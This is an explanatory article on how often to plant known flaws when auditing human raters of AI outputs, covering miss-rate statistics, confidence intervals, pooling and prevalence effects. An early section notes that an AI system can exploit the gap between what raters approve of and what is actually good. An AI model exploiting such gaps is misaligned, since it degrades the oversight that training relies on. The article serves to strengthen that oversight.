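# How often to plant flaws when auditing the human raters of AI outputs

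## What an audit with planted flaws measures

Companies that build AI systems pay raters to judge the systems' outputs, such as answers, summaries or computer code, and use those judgements to train models or choose between them. Raters miss some of the faults in these outputs, but it is hard to know how many because nobody has a full list of the faults. In an audit with planted flaws, an auditor puts known errors into a small share of the outputs, mixes these with ordinary ones, and counts how many of the flawed outputs the rater marks as good.

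The auditor has to decide what share of the outputs should carry a planted flaw. A small share yields few observations, so the estimate is imprecise. A large share makes flaws more common than in ordinary work, which can change how the rater judges the other outputs. It also gives the rater more chances to learn what planted flaws look like.

The idea of planting flaws is older than AI training. Software testers seed faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes the use of this practice on AI-written code. Airport security systems similarly project images of fictional threats into X-ray pictures of real bags. Crowdsourcing added the gold question, which *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) defines as a question with a known answer.

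### How a missed flaw becomes training signal

Much of the raters' work feeds reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of outputs, developers train a reward model on these preferences, and the reward model then guides the training of the AI system (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, 2026). The reward model gives every output a score. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores (Liu, Cai and colleagues, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, 2025). Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices.

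If a rater overlooks a flaw in answer A and prefers it, fitting the reward model to that choice raises A's score. Occasional slips of this kind are noise, which mostly pulls the scores closer together. A type of flaw that raters regularly overlook does more harm, because it doesn't lower an answer's score and so training doesn't discourage it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a reward model learns what people approve of, and an AI system can exploit the gap between that and what is good. It also cites an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

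Suppose a rater reviews 1,000 outputs, ten of which contain a natural flaw, meaning one that the AI system produced itself. If the rater misses 45% of these flaws, an average of 4.5 flawed outputs will enter the training data marked as approved, and nothing in the records will distinguish them from the sound outputs that the rater approved.

A second rater helps only in part, because an auditor can investigate a disagreement when one rater misses a flaw, but the records show agreement when both miss it. If both raters in the invented case miss 45% of flaws and their misses are independent, about two of the ten flaws escape both of them (0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.20). If the same flaws are hard for everyone, the number can be as high as four or five. An auditor can't tell from the two sets of verdicts which of these is true, and Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can correlate across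 annotators. Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, met the problem while building a quality system for three people who transcribe calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, since all three could mishear the same word and agree on the wrong transcription.

Quality control still often starts from disagreement. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from the financial data company Bloomberg, advises managers to review the items on which annotators disagree first, and also to check a percentage of the agreed items. Checking agreed items can turn up flaws that every annotator missed, but it is slow when only 1% of outputs are flawed. In the invented case, a reviewer would have to read almost a thousand approved outputs to come across four or five flaws, and would have to notice flaws that the rater did not.

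Two experiments in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) give some idea of what raters miss. In one, an AI critic searched for problems in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In the other, a second person rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, and the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the critic had selected the answers behind the 24%, but they are consistent with a second rater missing much of what the first one missed.

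Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If these errors had occurred naturally, the pooled reports would have contained no sign of them. Human raters may have different blind spots from AI reviewers, but an error that every rater misses would also be absent from their reports.

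### One audit, step by step

Checking raters against known answers is routine in annotation work. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists it among the standard ways to estimate reliability, and *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) notes that items with known labels indicate a worker's expertise or attentiveness. But preference data often has no correct label, as *Users as Annotators* also points out. People may reasonably differ over which of two sound answers is better. A planted flaw avoids this problem by making one answer worse in a way that the auditor can document.

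The auditor takes one of the outputs that raters ordinarily see and edits a flaw into it. In a study by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as though they had found it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler. OpenAI wanted the bugs mainly to train AI critics, but it also tested how well people caught them. Contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers reviewed altered code, spending a median of about fifty minutes per example, and caught far fewer of the bugs than the AI critics did.

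The auditor keeps finished flaws, each with its explanation, in a flaw library and draws on it for the audit. Before using a flaw, the auditor should have somebody else confirm that it is one. If competent people dispute it, a rater who passes it has not clearly missed anything. Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for known items, which they call golden questions. The answer must be certain, and the item must have the same format as ordinary work. The rest of the output also needs to be sound, or the rater may object to some other defect and get credit for catching the planted one.

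Then the auditor mixes the altered outputs into the rater's queue at random. Scale AI's *Production Workflow*, a guide to its labelling platform, describes "evaluation tasks" that look to the worker like any other task. It recommends having at least 30 at the start of a project and refreshing them weekly so that workers do not learn which ones they are. *Benchmarks*, documentation from the annotation company iMerit, gives each newly allocated task a 10% chance of being a known item by default. Khan's annotators get three hidden known items in every batch of 30, which is also 10%. Tseng and colleagues recommend at least 5%, and more where many items require no annotation, to check that people are still paying attention.

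Most of this guidance covers labelling in general. Scale AI's *Generative Tasks with Rapid* comes closest to the rating of AI outputs. It describes a pipeline in which reviewers accept or reject a piece of written text. The project manager can set both the text the reviewer sees and the verdict that counts as correct. A text that contains an error and has "reject" as its correct verdict is effectively a planted flaw. AI laboratories have published little about whether they plant such flaws for the raters whose judgements train their own models.

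Some known items are sound outputs that the rater should accept, so the suppliers' percentages of known items can be higher than their percentages of planted flaws. If a platform makes 10% of tasks known items and half of those are sound, only 5% of tasks carry a planted flaw. The sound items also show how often the rater objects to work that has no flaws.

The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs that the rater passes as sound, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater marks as flawed. An auditor needs both, since a rater who marks everything as flawed has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Two further measures separate the rater's skill from their readiness to object. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the rater can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence the rater demands before marking an output as flawed. A rater who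 raises the criterion will miss more flaws and give fewer false alarms, with no change in sensitivity.

In *EduPanel* (2026), for example, experts checked the verdicts of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, and some of those verdicts contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct verdicts. Planted errors accounted for 312 of the 1,272 individual ratings, a planting rate of about a quarter.

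In that experiment, a catch was a low score for agreement with the AI's verdict. Planted errors had much less effect on the experts' own ratings. The experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's verdict contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. An audit that counts agreement scores can therefore report many catches that barely change the final data. It is safer to score whichever judgement goes into training.

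Last, the auditor removes the altered outputs from the data. Otherwise, every planted flaw that a rater missed would stay in the data as an approved example. iMerit's platform moves completed benchmark attempts to an archive, excludes them from the count of finished work and exports them separately. The unaltered originals can go back into the queue for ordinary rating, so the audit takes rater time but doesn't reduce the training data.

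### The number of planted flaws and the planting rate

The audit estimates the rater's miss rate by dividing the number of planted flaws missed by the number shown, n. A larger n allows a more precise estimate. The planting rate, s, is n divided by the number of outputs the rater reviews, and it determines how often the rater encounters a planted flaw. People easily confuse n and s because they rise and fall together in a job of fixed size, but the same n gives a different s in a job of a different size. For example, 50 planted flaws are 5% of 1,000 outputs but 0.5% of 10,000.

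The rater meets natural flaws as well. Natural prevalence, p, is the share of outputs that carry one. Experienced prevalence, q, is the share of outputs with any flaw, planted or natural. If the auditor plants at random, a share s of the outputs has a planted flaw, and of the remaining share, 1 − s, a fraction p has a natural one:

q = s + (1 − s)p

With natural prevalence at 1%, as in the invented case, the formula gives these values:

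| Outputs reviewed | Planted flaws (n) | Planting rate (s) | Experienced prevalence (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5.95% |

(An auditor who plants only in outputs already known to be sound gets 6% in place of 5.95%, a difference too small to matter.)

Planting fifty flaws in 1,000 outputs makes flaws about six times as common as they would otherwise be. Spreading the same fifty over 10,000 outputs makes flaws one and a half times as common and gives an estimate of about the same precision, but the rater has to review ten times as many outputs before the auditor has a result.

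### What the auditor wants to know

Whether a planting rate is too high depends on the target quantity, the number the audit is meant to estimate. Auditors use planted flaws to estimate three different quantities.

A developer needs the miss rate when no flaws are planted to judge data that raters produced without an audit, such as last year's labels or the work of a team audited one week in ten. In the invented case, this rate is 45%.

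If every batch contains planted flaws and always will, the audit is part of the raters' ordinary working conditions, so the miss rate that matters is the one under permanent planting. That miss rate was measured at one planting rate, and it may change if the auditor later halves the planting rate.

The ranking of raters is enough if the purpose is to decide who gets the difficult work or who needs more training.

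Suppose now that planted flaws are exactly as hard to catch as natural ones, and that at a planting rate of 5% the rater becomes more watchful and misses 35% of both kinds (this figure is also invented). The average audit result at this rate will be 35%. That is an unbiased estimate of the miss rate under permanent planting at 5%, but it is ten points too low as an estimate of the miss rate with no planting. A developer who applied it to 100,000 outputs rated without planting, with 1,000 natural flaws among them, would expect the rater to have missed 350 flaws, when the true figure is 450.

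The accuracy of the ranking depends on whether raters respond to planting in similar ways. Suppose a second rater misses 55% of flaws when none are planted. If planting lowers that rate to 40%, the audit still ranks the two raters correctly, although both figures are wrong for unaudited work. If planting lowers it to 30%, the audit ranks the worse rater first.

There is some evidence that well-disguised questions with known answers, called golden questions, can distinguish more accurate raters from less accurate ones. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues with 90 annotators on a preference dataset, annotators who answered every golden question correctly were also more accurate on the rest of the work than those who got at least one wrong. The gap was wider with realistic golden questions than with questions that openly told the annotator which option to pick. The experiment does not show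 what share of flaws any annotator misses in unaudited work.

Many uses that look like ranking depend on raters' absolute accuracy. Scale AI, for example, automatically removes workers whose accuracy on evaluation tasks falls below a threshold. If planting flaws makes everyone look ten points more accurate, some raters will pass the threshold who would miss it in ordinary work. Scale AI also uses golden tasks, which have known answers, to qualify evaluators for its public leaderboards of AI models. Those candidates know they are being tested, so the conditions are even further from ordinary work.

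### Where the error comes from

There are three reasons an audit's estimate can differ from the rate at which raters would miss flaws if none were planted. First, the estimate has sampling error, because chance moves the count of missed flaws up or down when the number planted is limited. Second, a flaw that a person wrote on purpose may be easier or harder to notice than one the AI system produced. Third, planting makes flaws more common, and people tend to miss fewer flaws and raise more false alarms when flaws are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this prevalence effect in individual labellers and in their pooled answers.

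The three add up:

estimate − miss rate with no planting = sampling error + planted–natural difference + prevalence shift

In this example, planted and natural flaws can differ in how hard they are to catch. Suppose the auditor plants 50 flaws among 1,000 outputs and the rater misses 13 of them, so the audit reports a miss rate of 26%. Over a very long audit of the same kind, the rater would miss 28% of planted flaws and 35% of natural ones. With no planting, the rater would miss 45% of natural flaws. If the target is the miss rate without planting, the audit's figure is 19 points too low: 2 points from sampling error (26% vs. 28%), 7 from the planted–natural difference (28% vs. 35%), and 10 from the prevalence shift (35% vs. 45%). If the target is the miss rate under permanent planting, the prevalence shift doesn't count as error, and the figure is 9 points too low.

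A real auditor sees only the 26%. The usual confidence interval, which is wide at 50 planted flaws, accounts only for sampling error. The planted–natural difference depends on the flaw library, and its direction is not obvious in advance. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than natural bugs, but an earlier rater had already caught every natural bug in that comparison. Litvak says that nobody knows how the 100 planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. The prevalence shift depends on the planting rate. The auditor can reduce the shift by lowering that rate, but the audit will then yield fewer observations or take longer. Planting ten times as many flaws at the same 5% rate would shrink the typical sampling error to about a third but leave the other 17 points unchanged.

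## How many planted flaws a usable estimate needs

A low planting rate leads to wide error bars only if the size of the job is fixed. If the auditor can run the audit longer or combine results from several raters, a low rate can give as precise an estimate as a high one, though both options have limits.

### Error bars at different planting rates

Suppose that a rater misses a share m of planted flaws and that the auditor plants n of them. If the judgements are independent of each other, the standard error of the estimated miss rate is

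√(m(1 − m)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true miss rate, and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. With a miss rate of 45% and 50 planted flaws, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points on either side of the estimate.

The table below applies the formula to 1,000 outputs. It holds the miss rate at 45% to show the effect of n alone, although in practice a higher planting rate can change the miss rate.

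| Planting rate | Planted flaws (n) | Standard error | 95% half-width | Range around 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16 points | 31 points | 14% to 76% |
| 2% | 20 | 11 points | 22 points | 23% to 67% |
| 5% | 50 | 7 points | 14 points | 31% to 59% |
| 20% | 200 | 3.5 points | 7 points | 38% to 52% |

An auditor learns very little from ten planted flaws. With an estimated miss rate of 45%, the rater could plausibly be missing anywhere from one flaw in six to three in four. Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of planted flaws, so halving them takes four times as many. Getting them down to ±5 percentage points takes about 380 planted flaws, and ±3 points takes more than 1,000.

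### Intervals for small samples

The formula uses the true miss rate, which the auditor doesn't know, so auditors usually substitute the observed rate. This works badly in small samples. If a rater misses none of ten planted flaws, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the auditor were certain. If the rater misses one, the interval runs from −9% to 29%.

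Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the normal approximation on simulated test results with known success rates. Even with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already found that its coverage is erratic and that the textbook advice on when to trust it is misleading.

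Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, with certain Bayesian intervals as an alternative. To build it, the auditor calculates the standard error for each possible true miss rate and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of their standard errors of the observed rate. One miss in ten planted flaws gives an interval from 2% to 40%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial probabilities directly and contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level requires, but Bowyer and colleagues note that it is usually wider than necessary.

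In the invented audit, the rater missed 13 of 50 planted flaws, which gives a Wilson interval of 16% to 40%. This interval contains the rater's long-run miss rate on planted flaws (28%) but not the rater's miss rate without planting (45%).

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a software package for AI evaluations that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. An audit with ten planted flaws would fall below this minimum, which Arawjo bases only loosely on simulations.

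### When a rater catches every planted flaw

A rater who catches all n planted flaws has an observed miss rate of zero, but the true rate may be higher. A rater with miss rate m catches n flaws in a row with probability (1 − m)^n. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this exact bound for small medical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for larger n the bound is close to 3/n.

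This approximation is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. An auditor can use it the same way. If a rater catches all of 50 planted flaws, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%, and if the rater catches all of 200, it could be as high as 1.5%. To show that a rater misses less than 1% of flaws, the auditor would need the rater to catch all of about 300.

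A short run of catches is weak evidence that a rater is reliable. A rater who misses 45% of flaws will still catch five planted flaws in a row about 5% of the time. Among twenty such raters, one on average would catch all five.

### Telling two raters apart

Comparing two raters takes more planted flaws than estimating the miss rate of one, since both estimates contain sampling error. If raters A and B each review n planted flaws, and each sees a different set, the standard error of the difference between their miss rates is

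√(m_A(1 − m_A)/n + m_B(1 − m_B)/n)

Suppose A misses 45% of flaws and B misses 35%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. For that, the true difference of 10 points has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.65)/0.10² ≈ 370

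Each rater therefore has to review about 370 planted flaws, which means about 7,400 outputs if 5% contain a planted flaw. If B missed 25%, a gap of 20 points, each rater would have to review only about 85 planted flaws.

With 50 planted flaws per rater, the auditor would detect the 10-point difference less than one time in five and would rank the worse rater first about 13% of the time. An auditor might accept those error rates when deciding who gets extra training, but they are too high for deciding whom to dismiss.

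Giving both raters the same planted flaws can reduce the number needed, because the auditor can then compare the raters flaw by flaw, and differences in difficulty between flaws largely cancel out. If the correlation between the two raters' misses is 0.3, the number needed falls from about 370 to about 260.

### Longer audits and larger teams

None of these formulas includes the planting rate, so an auditor who wants 200 observations can plant flaws in 20% of 1,000 outputs or in 1% of 20,000.

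Airports use the slower method. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 baggage screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted threats in 2.9% of bags. They wanted to know how many planted threats a screener had to see before their hit rate (the share they caught) was reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance.

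To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split each screener's planted threats into two random halves and checked how well the hit rates in the two halves agreed. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 planted threats per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication but advise at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the screener. At the airport's planting rate, each screener would have to check roughly 4,300, 7,400 and 16,600 bags to reach these three levels.

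The average screener met 345 planted threats in half a year, enough for a reliability of 0.8. Rating AI outputs can be much slower. OpenAI's code reviewers took about fifty minutes per example. At that pace, one rater would need over 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to review 1,000 outputs, which would include 50 planted flaws at a rate of 5%. At a rate of 1%, reaching 50 would take about two years. Running a longer audit can realistically replace dense planting when each judgement takes seconds or a few minutes, but is much less realistic for long code reviews.

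Running an audit for longer also does little to help if the planted items are too easy. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 screeners of cabin baggage for seven months, with one planted threat in every 50 bags. Hit rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33, even over all seven months, because most screeners caught nearly everything and their scores hardly differed. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, who saw harder threats, planted in one of every 30 bags, the correlation was already 0.70 after one month. The cabin and checked baggage systems also displayed threats differently, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

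Pooling raters is quicker. Twenty raters who each review 1,000 outputs at a planting rate of 1% together supply 200 observations. If the observations are independent, the half-width for the team's average miss rate is 7 points, the same as for one rater at a planting rate of 20%. The estimate for each rater still has a half-width of 31 points, so pooling can show the developer how many flaws the team lets into the training data but not which raters let them in.

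### Drift and clustering

Longer audits rely on the rater's performance staying the same. Buser and colleagues saw the average hit rate rise over the four years. Screeners may have improved with experience or training, or they may have grown familiar with the planted images, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations. As more screeners approached a perfect score, they became harder to tell apart, and the number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last.

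Suppose a rater's miss rate falls steadily from 55% to 35% over a year. A year-long audit would estimate it at about 45%, with narrow error bars if the auditor planted many flaws. That estimate is fair for the year as a whole but ten points too high for the rater's current work. The auditor could look for the change by comparing the first six months, which would average 50%, with the last six, which would average 40%. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 400 planted flaws in each half.

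Pooled judgements also provide less information than the same number of independent judgements, because they come in clusters. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. A hard passage lowers the score on all its questions, so ten questions about it provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages. In an audit, judgements cluster by rater, since some people miss more flaws than others, and by flaw, since some flaws are harder to spot.

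Take 200 judgements again, and suppose that raters' true miss rates vary around 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If R raters supply equal shares of the judgements, the standard error for the average of the wider workforce is

√(0.10²/R + (0.45 × 0.55 − 0.10²)/200)

With twenty raters, the half-width is 8 points, slightly more than the 7 points the simple formula gives. With four raters, it is 12 points. Planting another 1,000 flaws for the same four raters would reduce it only to about 10, because the auditor would still have seen only four people.

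Reusing flaws has a similar effect. If the auditor gets 200 judgements by showing the same ten flaws to twenty raters, and flaws differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 25 points, the half-width is about 17 points, even if all raters are equally good. A flaw library of ten items is a small sample of flaws, however many people review it. (It also gives raters more chances to recognise the repeats.)

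Statisticians correct for clustering by adding the correlations within clusters to the standard error. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected confidence intervals still fell short of their stated coverage when samples were small. They recommend Bayesian models that represent the clusters directly.

### Separate counts for each type of flaw

An overall miss rate can hide large differences between types of flaw. A rater who misses 10% of factual errors and 80% of omissions has a miss rate of 45% if the auditor plants equal numbers of both.

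To find such a gap, the auditor needs enough planted flaws of each type. Splitting 50 planted flaws equally among five types leaves ten of each, and the half-width for a type with a 45% miss rate is then back to 31 points. Drug safety researchers have the same problem when they look for side effects in subgroups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups, with the size of the subgroup as n. A rater who catches all ten planted flaws of one type may therefore still miss up to 26% of flaws of that type. This figure comes from the exact formula, because ten flaws are too few for the approximation.

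Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each group from its own data alone (no pooling) and assuming that all groups are the same (complete pooling). The analyst estimates how similar the groups are and moves each group's estimate towards the average accordingly. A case study for the statistical software Stan distinguishes these three approaches to repeated yes-or-no results.

For example, suppose twenty raters review ten planted flaws each and miss 45% overall, and one of them misses eight of the ten. No pooling puts this rater's miss rate at 80%, and complete pooling puts it at 45%. Suppose the auditor has estimated that true miss rates vary between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a common model of this kind, the team average then counts as much as about 24 observations of the rater's own (0.45 × 0.55/0.10² − 1). The partially pooled estimate is

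(24 × 45% + 10 × 80%)/(24 + 10) ≈ 55%

Eight misses in ten are some evidence that the rater is worse than average, but a fairly typical rater could also miss that many through bad luck. If the rater had missed 80 out of 100, the same calculation would give 73%, because there would be more evidence about that particular rater.

Partial pooling usually reduces the average error across raters, but it makes an exceptionally bad rater look better than they are. It also depends on a good estimate of how much raters differ, which is hard to get from a handful of people. The same method works for types of flaw, but it is riskier there because a few good results on factual errors are weak evidence that the rater notices omissions.

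### The square-root rule for control questions

*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) gives an often-cited answer to how many known items to use. The workers estimate quantities such as prices, and in the basic model each answer is the true value plus the worker's personal bias plus random noise. Each worker has time for ℓ items. The organiser makes k of them control items, whose answers are already known, and uses the rest for items of real interest.

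In the simpler of their two methods, the organiser measures each worker's bias on the control items, subtracts it from the worker's other answers, and averages the corrected answers. The expected squared error of the result is

(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the number of workers who answer each item of interest. More control items reduce the factor 1 + 1/k, but they also reduce r, because each worker has fewer answers left for the real items. The gains run out quickly. With ten control items, the error is 10% higher than if the organiser knew the biases exactly, and with thirty it is 3% higher. The best k is close to √ℓ.

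For a worker with 100 items, that means about 10 control items, or 10% of the work. The best share falls to about 3% (32 control items) for 1,000 items and 1% (100) for 10,000. If workers differ in how noisy their answers are, the best number rises to about √(2ℓ), and if they differ in both bias and noise, to about √(3ℓ). *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) repeats the square-root version as a rule of thumb.

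The other method, joint estimation, also scores workers on the items of interest, by comparing each worker's answers with everyone else's. It needs fewer control items, about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of items of interest. A worker with 50 items would get about seven control items under the square-root rule, but five under joint estimation if there are 100 items of interest, and two or three if there are 400.

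Joint estimation can do badly, however, when its model of the workers is wrong. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers but analysed the data with a model that assumed no bias, the best number of control items rose to almost half of the items each worker answered. Even then, joint estimation did worse than the simpler method. They also tried both methods on real data from students guessing the prices of household goods and forecasters predicting American football results. The predicted numbers of control items matched the football data well but were somewhat too low for the price data.

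The square-root rule is unsuited to measuring a miss rate. It minimises the error in the workers' combined answers, which requires only a rough correction for each worker. In an audit, the rater's score is itself the result. Under the rule, a rater with 1,000 outputs would get 32 control items. Even if all 32 contained flaws, the confidence interval at a miss rate of 45% would have a half-width of 17 points.

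Joint estimation is an even worse guide, because it relies on agreement between workers. In the price data, the students tended to underestimate prices, and comparing their estimates could not have revealed this without some known prices. Comparing raters likewise can't reveal flaws that they all overlook. A few control items can correct a constant bias in price estimates, but they can't show which of many types of flaw the raters miss.

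### False alarms and outputs known to be sound

Planted flaws provide no information about false alarms. Counting every objection to an ordinary output as a false alarm overstates the rate, because some ordinary outputs contain natural flaws and the rater is right to object to them. Suppose a rater reviews 1,000 ordinary outputs, misses 45% of natural flaws and wrongly objects to 2% of sound outputs. If 10% of the outputs contain a natural flaw, the rater flags 55 flawed outputs and 18 sound ones. Counting all 73 as false alarms gives a rate of 7.3% instead of 2%. If only 1% of the outputs contained a natural flaw, the count would give 2.5%.

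Airports have trouble measuring false alarms in cabin baggage screening. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that if a screener stops a bag with a real weapon in it, the system counts a false alarm because the weapon wasn't planted. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarm rates because many rejected bags in their data broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. The system for checked baggage avoided this problem by also inserting images of bags known to be harmless, which made up half of its planted images.

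An auditor of AI outputs can do the same with outputs that several careful reviewers have confirmed to be sound. The auditor can use many of these without raising experienced prevalence, and most of the work is in checking them. False alarm rates have sampling error too. Four false alarms on 200 sound outputs give an estimate of 2%, with a Wilson interval from about 1% to 5%.

The false alarm rate matters because a miss rate alone can't separate sensitivity from the criterion. Suppose one rater misses 45% of flaws and wrongly objects to 2% of sound outputs, while another misses 20% and wrongly objects to 9%. In the standard signal detection model, the two have the same sensitivity, and the second misses fewer flaws only by objecting on weaker evidence. Hofer and Schwaninger found that false alarm rates varied widely between screeners of checked baggage, and concluded that hit rates alone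 are a questionable measure of how well a screener detects threats.

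## How the share of flawed outputs changes what raters catch

In the invented audit, planting flaws in 5% of outputs lowered a rater's miss rate from 45% to 35%. Evidence for this prevalence effect comes mostly from studies of people who search images for something rare, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a tumour in a mammogram. The effect varies widely in size between experiments, and in some it disappears or reverses.

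### Why a rater who wants few errors misses rare flaws

Signal detection theory assumes that reading an output leaves the rater with a certain amount of evidence that it has a flaw, written as a single number x. Some sound outputs look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine, so x varies. In the standard model, x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of output. Its average is −d′/2 for sound outputs and +d′/2 for flawed ones, which makes the sensitivity d′ the distance between the two averages. The rater marks an output as flawed whenever x is above the criterion c. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

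miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

false alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

At experienced prevalence q, the share of all outputs that the rater judges wrongly is

qΦ(c − d′/2) + (1 − q)Φ(−c − d′/2)

Raising the criterion slightly adds misses in proportion to qφ(c − d′/2) and removes false alarms in proportion to (1 − q)φ(c + d′/2), where φ is the normal density. The total is smallest where the two are equal. The ratio of the two densities simplifies to exp(cd′), so at the minimum exp(cd′) = (1 − q)/q, and

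c = ln((1 − q)/q)/d′

The rarer flaws are, the more evidence a rater should demand before objecting. For a rater with d′ = 2, the formula gives these values:

| Experienced prevalence (q) | Criterion (c) | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 5.95% | 1.38 | 65% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

The rater is equally skilled in every row. Missing 83% of flaws minimises total errors when 2% of outputs are flawed, even though it sounds like negligence. Among 1,000 outputs, 20 of them flawed, a rater with the criterion at 0 would miss about 3 flaws and wrongly object to about 156 sound outputs, making about 159 errors. With the criterion at 1.95, the rater would miss about 17 flaws and wrongly object to one or two sound outputs, making about 18 errors.

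This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is K times as bad, the best criterion is lower by ln(K)/d′. At a prevalence of 2%, a rater who considers a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm should keep the criterion at 0. An employer who dismisses raters for missing planted flaws, but never for false alarms, in effect raises K. As long as K stays the same, though, it doesn't affect how far the criterion should move when prevalence changes.

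The table describes an ideal observer who knows q and d′ exactly. Real raters must learn the prevalence from experience, instructions or feedback, and people in experiments move their criterion less than the formula prescribes.

### Experiments with common and rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

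One objection is that the people who missed rare targets saw them but pressed the wrong key. Someone who answers "no target" nearly every time gets into a rhythm and may notice a target just after pressing. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let observers correct their last response, and the observers caught many of their mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity might not be a general cause of high miss rates.

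The same year, Wolfe and a larger group tested a harder task, finding guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of luggage. Observers missed 20% of the targets at a prevalence of 50% and 46% at 2%. They also raised fewer false alarms at 2%, which hitting the wrong key out of habit would not necessarily cause. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Hasty key presses therefore explain some of the misses in easy, fast tasks, but they probably don't explain misses by a rater who spends minutes on each output.

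In the experiment most relevant to auditors, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of fourteen hospital radiologists over nine months. Each case had a fictitious patient name and went to only one radiologist. The insertions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

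The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. All six readers found seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. False positives went from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, but the difference was not statistically significant.

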